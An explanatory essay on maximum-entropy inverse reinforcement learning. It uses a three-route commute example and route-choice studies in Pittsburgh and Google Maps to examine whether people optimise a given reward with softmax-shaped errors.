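# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and whether people optimise the reward they are given

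## The maximum-entropy model and what it assumes about people

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from a record of their behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a numerical reward, and a program learns by trial and error to maximise it. In the inverse problem, the researcher starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Engineers use it when a task is easy to demonstrate but hard to specify, such as driving or clearing a table. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of infers travellers' route preferences from 110 million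 Google Maps trips.

Any method that infers what people want from their actions needs a rule that connects the two. The most common rule is the maximum-entropy model, in which a person pursues a reward but makes random errors, and errors that lose more reward are rarer. Whether people err in this way is a separate question from whether they pursue the particular reward that a researcher has written down for them.

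### One driver, three routes

A driver's morning trip from home to work can be described as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task with several steps. Each junction is a state, and each road out of a junction is an action. The process also includes the chances of moving from one state to another and a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action. The driver is assumed to want the largest possible total reward. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A demonstration is a recorded trip, with its junctions and turnings in order.

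From home, the driver can take the motorway, which reaches work in 10 minutes, or the town road. After 4 minutes, the town road splits into Market Street, which takes another 7 minutes, and the river road, which takes another 9. So the three routes take 10, 11 and 13 minutes. If each minute reduces the reward by one unit and nothing else affects it, the routes' total rewards are −10, −11 and −13.

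Given this reward, the solution to the forward problem is trivial, which is to take the motorway every day. Suppose instead that the researcher does not know the reward and has only a log of 100 mornings, in which the driver took the motorway 60 times, Market Street 30 times and the river road 10 times. The inverse problem is to infer from this log what the driver wants.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

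If a driver took the motorway on all 100 mornings, a reward of −1 per minute would make that behaviour optimal, but so would −2 or −50. A reward of zero for everything would also work, because every route would then be equally good.

A subtler change to the reward function gives the driver 5 units for arriving at the split in the town road and takes away 5 for leaving it, so the total for every route stays the same. Researchers call this potential shaping. In general, it adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here φ is any function of the state, and the discount factor γ is a number up to 1 that shrinks later rewards. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows that shaping changes neither the choices of a perfect optimiser nor those of the noisy one described below. Rewards in places the driver never reaches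 can also take any value. For the noisy model with a known level of noise and a fixed environment, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that shaping and unvisited places account for all of the ambiguity.

Competing rewards that fit the observed behaviour equally well make the same predictions only while the environment stays as it is. Rawat and Rust point out that the rewards' predictions can differ once the chances of moving between states change, and predicting behaviour under changed conditions is often the reason for wanting the reward.

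In the actual log, the driver took a slower route on 40 mornings. All three routes are optimal only if the penalty per minute is zero, but then the driver has no reason to prefer the motorway. We therefore need to replace the assumption of perfect choice with a model that allows for errors.

### From average features to exp(reward)

The model starts from an observation that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. Each path has a list of feature totals, f(path), such as its minutes, turns, or miles of each type of road. If the reward is a weighted sum of these totals, θ·f(path), then the average reward over many trips depends only on the average features. An imitator whose trips have the same average features as the driver's therefore earns the same average reward, whatever the weights θ are.

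The driver's average is 10.6 minutes, but many patterns of behaviour share that average. A driver who splits the mornings 60/30/10 has it, as do drivers who split them 80/0/20 or 40/60/0. Matching the average therefore does not determine which pattern the model should predict.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose between these distributions using a principle the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957, which is to pick the one with the highest entropy among all those that agree with the data. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and greatest when all outcomes are equally likely. The 80/0/20 split implies that the driver avoids Market Street, which an average of 10.6 minutes gives no reason to believe. Its entropy is 0.50, compared with 0.67 for 40/60/0 and about 0.90 for 60/30/10.

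The derivation takes a few lines of calculus.

1. Let P(path) be the unknown probability of each path. The quantity to maximise is the entropy, −Σ P(path) log P(path).
2. Impose two conditions. The probabilities must sum to one, and the average features under P must equal the observed average.
3. Attach a multiplier to each condition, λ for the sum and θ for the features (one number per feature), and add the conditions to the entropy. This is the usual Lagrangian method for maximising something under constraints.
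4. Differentiate with respect to P(path) and set the result to zero: −log P(path) − 1 + θ·f(path) + λ = 0.
5. Solve for P(path). The terms that are the same for every path collect into one constant, Z, which makes the probabilities sum to one:

P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z

A path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Two paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by the same factor.

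No reward appears in steps 1 to 4. The numbers θ are multipliers that enforce a match between averages, and the researcher interprets them as the weights of a reward function only afterwards. The algebra therefore provides no evidence that the driver has a reward. Gleave and Toyer call the reward interpretation "(somewhat) justified" because the resulting equations look like those of a planner pursuing θ·f.

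Suppose the rewards are −10 for the motorway, −11 for Market Street and −13 for the river road. Only differences in reward affect the probabilities, so we can subtract the motorway's reward from each before taking exponentials. This gives exp(0) = 1, exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 and exp(−3) ≈ 0.05, which sum to 1.42. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.71 for the motorway, 0.26 for Market Street and 0.04 for the river road.

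The usual way to adjust the amount of error is to multiply the reward by a rationality parameter, β, so that P(path) is proportional to exp(β × reward). The calculation above uses β = 1. At β = 2 the probabilities become 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002. At β = 0 each route has probability one third, and as β grows the driver approaches a perfect optimiser. Choosing with probability proportional to the exponential of value is called the softmax rule or Boltzmann rationality.

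Under this rule, the odds of the motorway against Market Street are exp(1), or about 2.7 to 1, whatever other routes exist. If the city closes the river road, the probabilities become 0.73 for the motorway and 0.27 for Market Street. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Its effects can look odd. If the city builds an identical motorway alongside the old one, the probability of using a motorway rises from 0.71 to 0.83, although the new road only duplicates an option the driver already had.

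### Fitting the reward to the log

To find θ from data, the researcher picks the weights under which the observed trips are most probable. This is ordinary maximum likelihood, and it leads to the same answer as the entropy argument. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to θ is simply

observed average features − average features expected under the model

For the driver there is one feature, minutes. With a starting weight of −1 per minute, the model's expected average trip is 10.36 minutes, while the logged average is 10.6. Because the logged average is higher, the weight should move up towards zero, meaning that the driver is less averse to lost minutes than the starting weight implies. Small steps in this direction end at a weight of about −0.61, where the model's expected average is also 10.6 minutes. The fitted probabilities are 0.59, 0.32 and 0.09, close to the logged 0.60, 0.30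 and 0.10, but the fit only guarantees that the averages match. When there are no chance events, the likelihood has a single peak, so the starting weight does not affect the result.

One can list every path when there are only three routes, but on a real road map the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing them all by making two passes through the network.

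The backward pass starts at the destination, which has a weight of 1. A road's weight is the exponential of its reward, multiplied by the weight of the junction it leads to. A junction's weight is the sum of the weights of its roads. With a reward of −1 per minute, the split in the town road has weight exp(−7) + exp(−9). The town road takes 4 minutes from home to the split, so its weight at home is exp(−4) times that, or exp(−11) + exp(−13). The motorway's weight is exp(−10). The probability of taking a road from a junction is the road's share of the junction's weight, which is 0.71 for the motorway at home and 0.88 for Market Street at the split.

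The forward pass then starts at home and calculates the probability of the driver being in each place. The driver takes the town road with probability 0.29 and then continues to Market Street with probability 0.88, so the probability of doing both is again 0.26. Multiplying each road's features by its expected number of visits, then adding the results, gives the expected features needed for the slope. The researcher adjusts θ and repeats both passes until the expected features match the average features of the observed routes.

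The published version of these passes computes the expected visits only approximately. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) reported this flaw in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and the original authors confirmed it to them. The paper's exact replacement recovered rewards better in experiments. Many online implementations had copied the approximate version, so the approximation may explain a small part of some published misfits between model and behaviour.

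The driver can also apply the softmax rule to the actions at each junction, valuing each action by the best route that follows it. This is easy to confuse with weighing whole paths, as above. At home the town road is then worth −11, because its value no longer counts the river road, and the three routes get probabilities of 0.73, 0.24 and 0.03. The two methods give similar probabilities here, but they can differ more. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good paths, two of which share their first stretch. Weighing whole paths gives each a probability of a third, while weighing actions gives the separate path a half and the other two a quarter each. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reserve the name Boltzmann rationality for the action-by-action version and list the two as separate standard models, alongside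 perfect optimality.

### Tasks with chance events

So far, each choice of road has had a certain outcome. Now suppose the driver can choose between the motorway, which takes 10 minutes, and a shortcut over a drawbridge, which takes 6 minutes when the bridge is down and 30 when it is up. The two are equally likely, and the driver cannot tell in advance which it will be. The shortcut takes 18 minutes on average, so a sensible driver avoids it.

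The 2008 paper handled chance by multiplying the weight of each path by the probability of the chance events along it. This approximation assumed that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour. With β = 1, the shortcut has weight ½exp(−6) + ½exp(−30) and the motorway has weight exp(−10), so the shortcut gets a probability of 0.96. The term for the lucky outcome, ½exp(−6), is much larger than the others, so the model predicts the driver's choice as though the driver could make sure the bridge was down.

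Gleave and Toyer give a more extreme example, a gamble with equal chances of a reward of 1 or −100. The 2008 formula treats the gamble as if a traveller could secure the good outcome by giving up log 2, or about 0.7, units of reward. A researcher who fitted this formula to the behaviour of sensible people would have to distort their rewards to explain why they avoid such gambles.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, repaired the model by changing what it maximises. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty of each action given only what the person has seen by then. Chance events do not contribute to it, and later events cannot influence earlier choices. The same steps as before, with causal entropy in place of entropy, lead to a pair of equations and a policy:

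Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average of V(s′) over the possible next states s′)

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a)), summing over the actions a

π(a | s) = exp(β (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

These are the soft Bellman equations. Q is the value of taking action a in state s, V is the value of being in state s, and π is the policy. The researcher solves them backwards from the end of the task. Replacing the log-of-a-sum in V with a plain maximum gives the standard equations for optimal planning, so the model is a softened version of perfect choice. Q is −18 for the drawbridge shortcut and −10 for the motorway, which gives the shortcut a probability of about 0.0003. In a task with no chance events and a fixed starting point, the causal version makes each route's probability proportional to exp(reward), so the three-route calculation is unchanged.

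Ziebart and colleagues also proved in 2010 that, among all policies consistent with the observed averages, the causal model's policy has the smallest worst-case prediction error, measured by log-loss. They tested the model in a helicopter simulator, using five deliberately imperfect attempts at hovering. An older method, which looks for a reward under which the demonstrations score higher than every alternative by a margin, produced a poor controller because no reward made the imperfect flights optimal. The causal model's controller did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost function.

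### What the randomness stands for

In the soft equations, having a second option adds value even when it is worse than the first, which, taken literally, means the driver enjoys variety. At the split in the town road, for example, the best option is worth −7, but V is −6.87.

Rawat and Rust describe how economics and inverse reinforcement learning interpret the randomness in the driver's choices differently. In economics, the driver makes no errors. Every morning each route carries some extra reward that the driver can see and the researcher cannot, such as a parcel to drop off near the river, and the driver picks the route with the highest total reward. If these hidden extras follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, with scale 1/β, the choice probabilities exactly match those of the soft equations. In most of inverse reinforcement learning, entropy is a bonus in the objective,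 so the driver prefers to randomise. Earlier work on a Bayesian form of the method treated the randomness as mistakes.

When the formulas coincide, a log of trips can't be used to distinguish a hidden reward from a taste for variety. But the right way to help the driver depends on which explanation is true. If the ten mornings on the river road were mistakes, a navigation app should have recommended the motorway, but not if the driver had parcels to drop off. In what follows, "error" means a departure from the best action under the stated reward, whatever the reason for it.

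### Only β times the reward is learnable

The fitted weight for the driver was −0.61 per minute. The derivation left β out, which is the same as setting it to 1. But β and the reward appear in the choice probabilities only as a product. A driver who loses one unit per minute and has β = 0.61 therefore has the same choice probabilities as a driver who loses ten units per minute and has β = 0.061, so more data on their choices cannot distinguish them.

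Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, show that in competitive games a careful player with little at stake looks the same as an erratic player with a lot at stake. They fix the overall size of the reward weights in advance. If the assumed size is wrong, the relative weights are still correct, but the estimated noise is off by the same factor as the assumption. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) does something similar for pairwise choices by forcing the weights to sum to one. These conventions make the numbers unique but don't measure how much anyone cares. If a second driver has a fitted weight of −1.2 per minute, a convention about units cannot determine whether that driver minds lost time twice as much as the first or is twice as careful.

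The fit still determines the relative weights, whatever β is. If it also gave each turn a weight of −0.2, one could conclude that the driver minds a turn about as much as 20 seconds of driving. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to taxi trips in Pittsburgh and accordingly reported the penalties for turns and road types in seconds.

In practice, most researchers simply choose a value of β. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a standard baseline that sets β for each demonstrator before fitting any reward. The alternative is to estimate β from a task in which the reward is already known. If the researcher knows that the driver loses exactly one unit per minute, then the fitted −0.61 implies that β is 0.61, which measures how error-prone the driver is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states that researchers cannot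 identify β without such a calibration reward. The estimate of β then depends on whether the person actually pursues the reward that the researcher has written down.

### Three claims about people

The maximum-entropy model and its applications draw on three claims, which papers do not always keep apart.

(A) The person acts as if pursuing some reward.

(B) The person pursues the given reward, meaning a reward function set in advance by the researcher, an employer or the rules of a game.

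(C) The person's errors follow the softmax rule.

Claim A rules out almost nothing unless the researcher restricts what counts as a reward. Rawat and Rust note that a researcher can always set an action's reward to the logarithm of its observed probability. The driver's rewards would then be −0.51 for the motorway, −1.20 for Market Street and −2.30 for the river road, which reproduce the 60/30/10 split exactly when β = 1. The same method would fit any other split equally well. The claim rules out more when the reward has to be a sum of a few listed features, or when the same reward has to predict what the driver does after a road closes.

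Claim B is much stronger than A because it specifies the reward, but it does not specify the shape of the errors. A chess player may want only to win and still repeatedly overlook long backward bishop moves, even when this loses the game. That player satisfies B but violates C, because the softmax rule makes serious errors rare. Conversely, a driver who cares about the view from the road, and whose errors in pursuing it follow the softmax rule exactly, satisfies C but violates B if the researcher has defined the reward as travel time.

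How much a method must assume about people depends on its purpose, and copying behaviour requires the least. Ziebart and colleagues point out that when the averages match, the learner performs as well as the demonstrator "regardless of the actual reward weights". This holds whatever weight the driver gives to a minute of travel, even a positive one, and it would hold even if the driver's trips had no purpose. A good imitation is therefore no evidence for A, B or C. An imitator that matches the driver's average also does no better than the driver, taking 10.6 minutes when 10 were possible.

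This holds only if the reward is a weighted sum of the listed features. The driver who splits the mornings 80/0/20 also averages 10.6 minutes, so the fit is the same as before, and the model puts 9% of trips on the river road. If this driver goes that way for the view, and the view is not a listed feature, the imitation includes the view less than half as often as the driver's own trips do.

Inferring what someone wants, in order to advise or assist them, requires more assumptions than imitating them. Skalse and Abate point out that the inferred preferences must be the true ones if the aim is to understand a person, but not if it is only to imitate them. Inferring true preferences requires claim A in its restricted form and also claim C, because the method uses the softmax rule to convert frequencies into rewards. If C fails, the fitted reward is still well defined but need not be the person's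 own, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) observes.

A good fit does not guarantee that the inferred reward is correct. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports a test on simulated people with known biases. The softmax rule could imitate short-sighted planners well, but it could not imitate some over-optimistic planners under any reward. In both groups, fitting β sometimes failed to recover the true reward because all the candidate rewards explained the behaviour about equally well. Because these were simulations, they show that the failure can happen but not how often it happens with real people.

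Learning from comparisons also relies on claim C. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train language models, people choose the better of two outputs and software infers a reward from their choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the softmax rule with a fixed β as the standard model of those choices, and proposes varying β so that judgements likely to be biased count for less. This relaxes the assumption of constant noise but keeps the softmax form. The 2023 survey mentions another variant, in which people follow the softmax rule 90% of the time and choose at random otherwise.

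Researchers depend on claim B when they want to learn about the planner, the process that turns a person's reward and beliefs into actions, biases included. The simplest case is measuring β against a calibration reward. In a study described by Rawat and Rust, Anderson and colleagues (2025) assume that a professional tennis server earns 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With that reward fixed, and with some restrictions on the form of beliefs, they can infer from the direction of the serves what the players believe about their chances. The most ambitious version, which Skalse and Abate trace to Shah and colleagues (2019), is to learn a model of the planner and the reward in separate steps. One way to do this is to train the planner model on tasks with a known reward, assuming that people pursue that reward, and then apply the model where the reward is unknown.

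If B is false in those tasks, the mistake will affect later tasks too. If the researcher assumes a reward of −1 per minute for a driver who in fact likes the river, the method will count each trip along the river as an error and underestimate how carefully the driver chooses. When that estimate is used in the next task, the method will give too little weight to choices that the driver made with care. Neither the truth of claims A and C nor a larger sample would prevent this.

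The claims are hard to test one at a time, because a test of the reward usually assumes something about the errors, and a test of the errors assumes a reward. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that we cannot infer both from behaviour without further assumptions. This leaves researchers room to disagree about why people depart from the given reward. Some think people are close enough to noisy optimisers that the model works well for most purposes. Others think people do pursue a reward but plan badly or hold wrong beliefs, so a better model of the planner would explain what looks like noise. The most sceptical think people often pursue aims other than the given reward, or have no fixed reward for any method to find.

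## The view that people are close enough to noisy optimisers

Researchers who model people as noisy optimisers think that people mostly choose well and make large mistakes less often than small ones. They think the softmax rule describes this behaviour closely enough to predict what people will do and infer what they want, but they don't claim that people calculate exponentials when they choose. They can support this view with several arguments that lead to the softmax rule and nearly two decades of work predicting which roads people take.

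### Arguments for the softmax rule

The best-known argument comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who in 1959 took the independence of irrelevant alternatives as an axiom. Under this axiom, the odds of someone choosing the motorway over Market Street stay the same whatever other routes are open. It follows that each option has a fixed weight and that people choose it with probability proportional to that weight. Pitis shows in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) that the weights are exponential in the options' values if the odds between two options also depend only on the difference in their values.

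Let ψ(d) be the odds in favour of an option that is better by d. The motorway beats Market Street by one minute, and Market Street beats the river road by two. The odds of the motorway against the river road are the product of the odds for those two comparisons, so ψ(3) = ψ(1) × ψ(2). The same must hold for gaps of any size. If better options are always more likely, the only function that satisfies this is ψ(d) = exp(βd). Odds of 2 to 1 for one minute therefore imply 4 to 1 for two minutes and 8 to 1 for three. The odds in the driver's log are 2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 6 to 1, and chance could easily produce differences of that size in 100 mornings.

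The proof requires at least three options. With two, any rule that favours the better option more strongly as the gap grows satisfies the axiom. Pitis notes that this applies to the pairwise comparisons used to train language models, so the axiom alone does not justify the softmax form there.

Economists derive the same rule by adding a random term, hidden from the observer, to each option's reward, as in Daniel McFadden's random utility models of the 1970s. Independent terms with the same Gumbel distribution produce softmax choice. John Yellott proved in 1977 that if there are three or more options, and the terms are independent and share one distribution, only the Gumbel distribution gives the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under those conditions, Luce's axiom and McFadden's Gumbel terms amount to the same assumption about people.

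Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, start from people's limited abilities. Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people satisfice, meaning they settle for an option that is good enough. Jeon and colleagues formalise this by requiring the person's expected reward to fall short of the best available by some amount ε. Among all the distributions that meet this condition, the softmax rule has the highest entropy, and its β falls as ε rises. At a reward of −1 per minute, the driver in the log loses 0.6 minutes a day compared with the best route, which gives the same β of 0.61 as the earlier fit. A driver who picked routes at random would lose 1.33 minutes a day and have a β of zero.

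The softmax rule differs somewhat from Simon's idea of satisficing. A driver who accepts any route under 12 minutes, and tosses a coin between the motorway and Market Street, loses half a minute on average and never takes the river road. A driver who follows the softmax rule with the same average loss takes the river road on 7% of trips. Maximising entropy is a cautious way to guess someone's choices when only the average loss is known, but it is not evidence that the person's errors follow the softmax distribution.

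Another argument assumes that thinking takes energy. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a result by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun about an agent that starts out indifferent between its options and has limited energy for finding out which are good. The softmax rule is the best policy for such an agent, with β standing for the energy available. On this account, choosing with some randomness is a sensible way to save energy. Cundy and Filan also list studies that have used the rule to explain how people bet and how they look at advertisements.

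Pitis extends the axioms to tasks with several steps. Pitis assumes Luce's condition on odds, and also requires that better actions be more likely and that an action's probability depend only on how much value the agent would lose without it. Together with standard assumptions about how the agent values chance events, these conditions imply the softmax rule and the soft Bellman equations. They also let us interpret the entropy bonus as the value of being able to choose. At the split in the town road, the choice is worth −6.87, while a lottery that picked the roads with the same probabilities would be worth −7.24.

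Pitis offers these axioms as rules for how an agent should choose, and contrasts this with Luce's attempt to model human choice. A designer might want an agent to follow the axioms because actions can then be added or removed without recalibrating the rest, but that is no reason to think that the driver follows them.

These arguments agree, which makes the softmax rule a sensible default. Their agreement is weaker evidence about people, because some of the arguments assume the independence of irrelevant alternatives and the others assume either a particular cost of thinking or that only an average is known. Pitis suggests fixing two options and checking whether their odds change when other options are added or removed, a test that would work on people as well as on programs.

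### The Pittsburgh taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on driving in the paper that introduced it. They recorded 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh by GPS for 12 weeks, at all times of day, collecting over 100,000 miles and more than 3,000 hours of driving. They matched the traces to a map of over 300,000 road segments and cut them into about 13,000 trips, treating a long enough stop as the end of a trip. They described each path by 22 features: the miles driven on each type of road and the number of turns of each type. They fitted one set of weights for all the drivers on a fifth of the usable trips, and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

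| Model | Route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Learned reward, maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Learned reward, softmax over actions | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Learned reward, softmax over whole paths | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The maximum-entropy model, in the last row, matches 6.4 percentage points more of the distance than the fastest-route model, a little under a quarter of what that model missed. Some of the gain may be due to a weak baseline, which estimated travel times from the speed of each road and ignored traffic. The maximum-margin model, the older method from the helicopter test, already achieves nearly half of the gain. The improvement therefore reflects both a richer reward and a better way to fit a reward to imperfect trips.

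If the given reward is travel time, these results count mildly against the claim that people pursue it (claim B). They support the claim that drivers act as if pursuing some weighted sum of road features (the restricted form of claim A). They provide almost no evidence about the shape of the errors (claim C), because both columns score only a model's single best guess. The study's one score that depends on the errors is the average log-probability of the recorded paths, which was −6.85 for softmax over whole paths and −7.91 for softmax over actions. The whole-path version therefore gave a typical recorded route nearly three times the probability. But the study did not compare these two softmax rules with any other pattern of error.

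Ziebart and colleagues dropped about 30% of the trips before modelling because they covered fewer than ten road segments, were too cyclic or had too much GPS noise. They don't report how many trips they dropped for each reason. Dropping very short or badly recorded trips does little harm. Dropping cyclic trips is more of a problem, because a model of travel to a destination cannot explain a cab circling in search of a fare. The 78.79% score therefore covers only trips that already looked like journeys from one place to another.

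*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper, used the same drivers but added the time of day, accidents, congestion and closures, and gave every road segment its own adjustable cost. The share of distance matched rose to 82.6%, compared with 72.5% for the fastest route. The paper also trained its model on 80% of the trips, up from 20%, so the better score partly reflects more data.

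Even a perfect model of a noisy optimiser would fall well short of 100% on such tests. The driver with the 60/30/10 log takes no route more than 60% of the time, so predicting a single route can't be right more often than that. Ziebart and colleagues also asked 21 students to choose between seven routes for a familiar trip, under six conditions such as rush hour or fresh snow. At most eight students chose the same route under any condition, and 15 changed their choice with the conditions. Measuring how much of the remaining gap comes from errors in the model would require many trips by the same person between the same two places.

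### From Pittsburgh to Google Maps

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* cites an earlier study of 102 drivers in which only 35% of 2,517 routes were the fastest according to commercial route-planning software. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (Kim, Kang and Sohn, 2026) cites studies in which 40 to 60% of travellers took the objectively fastest route, even after allowing for congestion. A model that assumed people minimise time would predict the wrong route for about half of them.

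The largest test of the alternative is *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), which used a road network with 200 million states and 10 million evaluation trips. Worldwide, the fastest route matched 38.9% of driving trips exactly. Adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8%, and the learned reward reached 49.6%.

A smaller comparison in nine metropolitan areas helps explain the gain. The route with hand-tuned penalties exactly matched 42.7% of trips. The maximum-entropy model with a weighted sum of road features matched 45.2%, and so did softmax over actions, so this measure could not separate the two versions of the rule. Giving every road segment its own reward raised the maximum-entropy model's match rate to 49.2%.

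Some of those individual rewards correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly treated a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the fitted model gave the gated stretch a large positive reward. This improved the predictions, but it isn't evidence that drivers like passing the gate.

The trips came from people using the app's navigation mode, many of whom were presumably following its directions. The researchers also removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long, much as in Pittsburgh. They acknowledge that some of the learned rewards will not reflect what users want.

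Learning the reward gives similar gains in the Pittsburgh and Google results, between 6 and 17 percentage points over a simple baseline, depending on the baseline and the measure. Gains of this size are useful to a company that serves millions of routes a day. They also suggest that most of these models' accuracy comes from assuming that people are trying to reach a destination without wasting much time.

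### Predicting "as if" people optimise

Many users of these models would admit that drivers do not have a reward function in their heads. They would reply that people behave as if they had one, and that researchers should judge a model by its predictions. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues similarly leave the source of the noise open in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*. A driver may have information that the researcher lacks, or the driver's decisions may be inherently random.

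There is good evidence for this defence, because models that treat drivers as purposeful predict their routes better than a model based on counts of their turns. In the Pittsburgh data, a Markov model, which copies how often drivers took each turn on the way to a given part of town, matched only about 62% of route distance. The fastest-route model did ten points better than the Markov model, and the maximum-entropy model with added context did twenty points better. The Markov model does poorly on trips that are rare in its data, whereas a model with a destination and a cost for each road can plan a route that never appears in the data.

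The advantage shrinks when the purpose is less obvious. In a preliminary test, Ziebart and colleagues modelled a day's activities for 12,248 people in the American Time Use Survey. Their model took 118.3 bits to encode a person's day, against 122.6 for a simple Markov model, where fewer bits mean better predictions. That is an improvement of under 4%, even though only their model used the time of day and each person's age and gender.

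Good predictions about similar trips do not show that it is safe to act on the inferred reward. Suppose that the driver took Market Street on 30 mornings because a child needed a lift to a school there. The fitted weight of −0.61 per minute predicts Market Street on 32% of mornings, which is nearly right and will remain so while the roads and the school run stay the same. If roadworks then add five minutes to Market Street, the model predicts that the driver will use it on 2% of mornings, but the driver still uses it on 30% because the child still has to get to school. A navigation app that acted on the same fit would recommend the motorway on the mornings when the child needs a lift.

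Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, give the example of a driver who avoids a toll road. The driver might be sensitive to the price, have a school deadline, lack access to a vehicle or not know about the road. The road might also have been congested, or the GPS record might have a gap. A flexible enough reward function can fit the driver's behaviour whichever of these six explanations is true, but they lead to different predictions about what would happen if the toll changed.

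Their review, which covers work up to August 2026, finds the strongest evidence for planning on large networks, for rewards that depend on context and for inference from incomplete records. Evidence about actual interventions, or about applying a learned reward to a different road network, is much more limited. McFadden's forecast for a new rail line is an early example of the kind of test needed. In the Google study, models trained on one region were less accurate in others. The paper attributes this to local preferences, though local map errors could have the same effect.

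Route models are usually scored by comparing their predictions with past trips, which has a related weakness. A model would be marked wrong for choosing a route that the driver had never heard of but would have preferred. A high score is therefore better evidence that a model can forecast traffic than that it can give good advice.

### The duplicate-option problem

Another problem for the "as if" defence is that the softmax rule can give implausible predictions. Gérard Debreu raised this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book, and economists now usually explain it with an example about buses. Half the commuters in a town drive to work and half take a red bus. The bus company then paints half of its buses blue. This makes no difference to the commuters, but the softmax rule now has three equally good options and gives each of them a third, so the predicted share of drivers falls from a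 half to a third.

The twin motorway in the earlier example works the same way, and it also distorts the inferred reward. A driver who loses one unit of reward per minute, has a β of 1, and treats the two motorways as one road still takes a motorway on 71% of trips. A researcher who lists the motorways as separate options will find fewer motorway trips than the model predicts, and will conclude that the driver cares less about time than they do. The fitted weight will be about −0.63 per minute instead of −1.

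Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The softmax rule gives the ten paraphrases a combined 91% of the probability. Pitis also cites work by Xu and colleagues (2023) on reinforcement learning from human feedback, where near-duplicate candidate answers can lead a reward model to rank answers wrongly.

McFadden's own solution, from 1978, is the nested logit model. The researcher sorts similar options into groups, and the person chooses between groups and then within a group. A group's value is

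(1/β_group) log Σ exp(β_group × value), summing over the options in the group

and the choice between groups follows the softmax rule with the ordinary β. If the two motorways form a group with a β_group of 10, the group is worth −9.93, hardly more than the −10 of a single motorway. The probability of taking a motorway is then 0.72, against 0.83 under the plain softmax rule. When β_group equals the ordinary β, the model reduces to the softmax rule.

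The researcher has to choose the groups in advance, which is easy for buses but hard for roads, because a route may share its first mile with one alternative and its last mile with another. Valuing actions one junction at a time sometimes helps by accident. In the earlier example with three equally good paths, it makes the separate path more likely than either of the two that overlap, which is roughly the pattern needed in the bus example. But Ziebart and colleagues point out that the probabilities change on the return trip, even though the roads are the same.

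Transport researchers have developed several other remedies, which Tran and colleagues review. Path-size logit gives a route less weight the more it overlaps with other routes, but the researcher first has to list the candidate routes. Nested recursive logit doesn't need this list, and it lets the amount of noise vary across the network. Perturbed utility models spread travellers over all the roads at once, so routes that share a road affect each other directly. They predict the flow on each road, but different sets of individual trips can add up to the same flows, so these models are less useful for learning what one person wants.

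These remedies still assume that people pursue a reward with some noise, but they drop the simple softmax form of that noise. This is reasonable for forecasting traffic but more awkward for inferring preferences, because the inferred reward now also depends on which options the researcher treats as similar.

Kim and colleagues go further and remove all noise from the choice. In their model, each traveller has a perceived cost for every road, which varies randomly around a level that depends on the person, the trip and the traffic. The traveller always takes the route with the lowest total. They report that this reproduces recorded routes better than standard route-choice models. But almost any sensible route has the lowest total under some set of perceived costs, so they have to tie those costs to average travel times to get a usable answer. A driver on the river road is then optimising perfectly,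 but with a private estimate of the travel time, and the model does not show whether that estimate reflects a liking for the river or a mistaken belief about how long the road takes.

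## The view that people optimise, but plan badly or hold wrong beliefs

Many researchers think that human errors often arise because people try to pursue a reward but plan with biased shortcuts or false beliefs about how the world works. Such errors are systematic, meaning they lean in one direction and recur whenever the situation does. For example, a driver who thinks the river road takes 9 minutes, when it really takes 13, has a good reason to prefer it to a 10-minute motorway, and will make the same mistake every morning until something corrects the belief.

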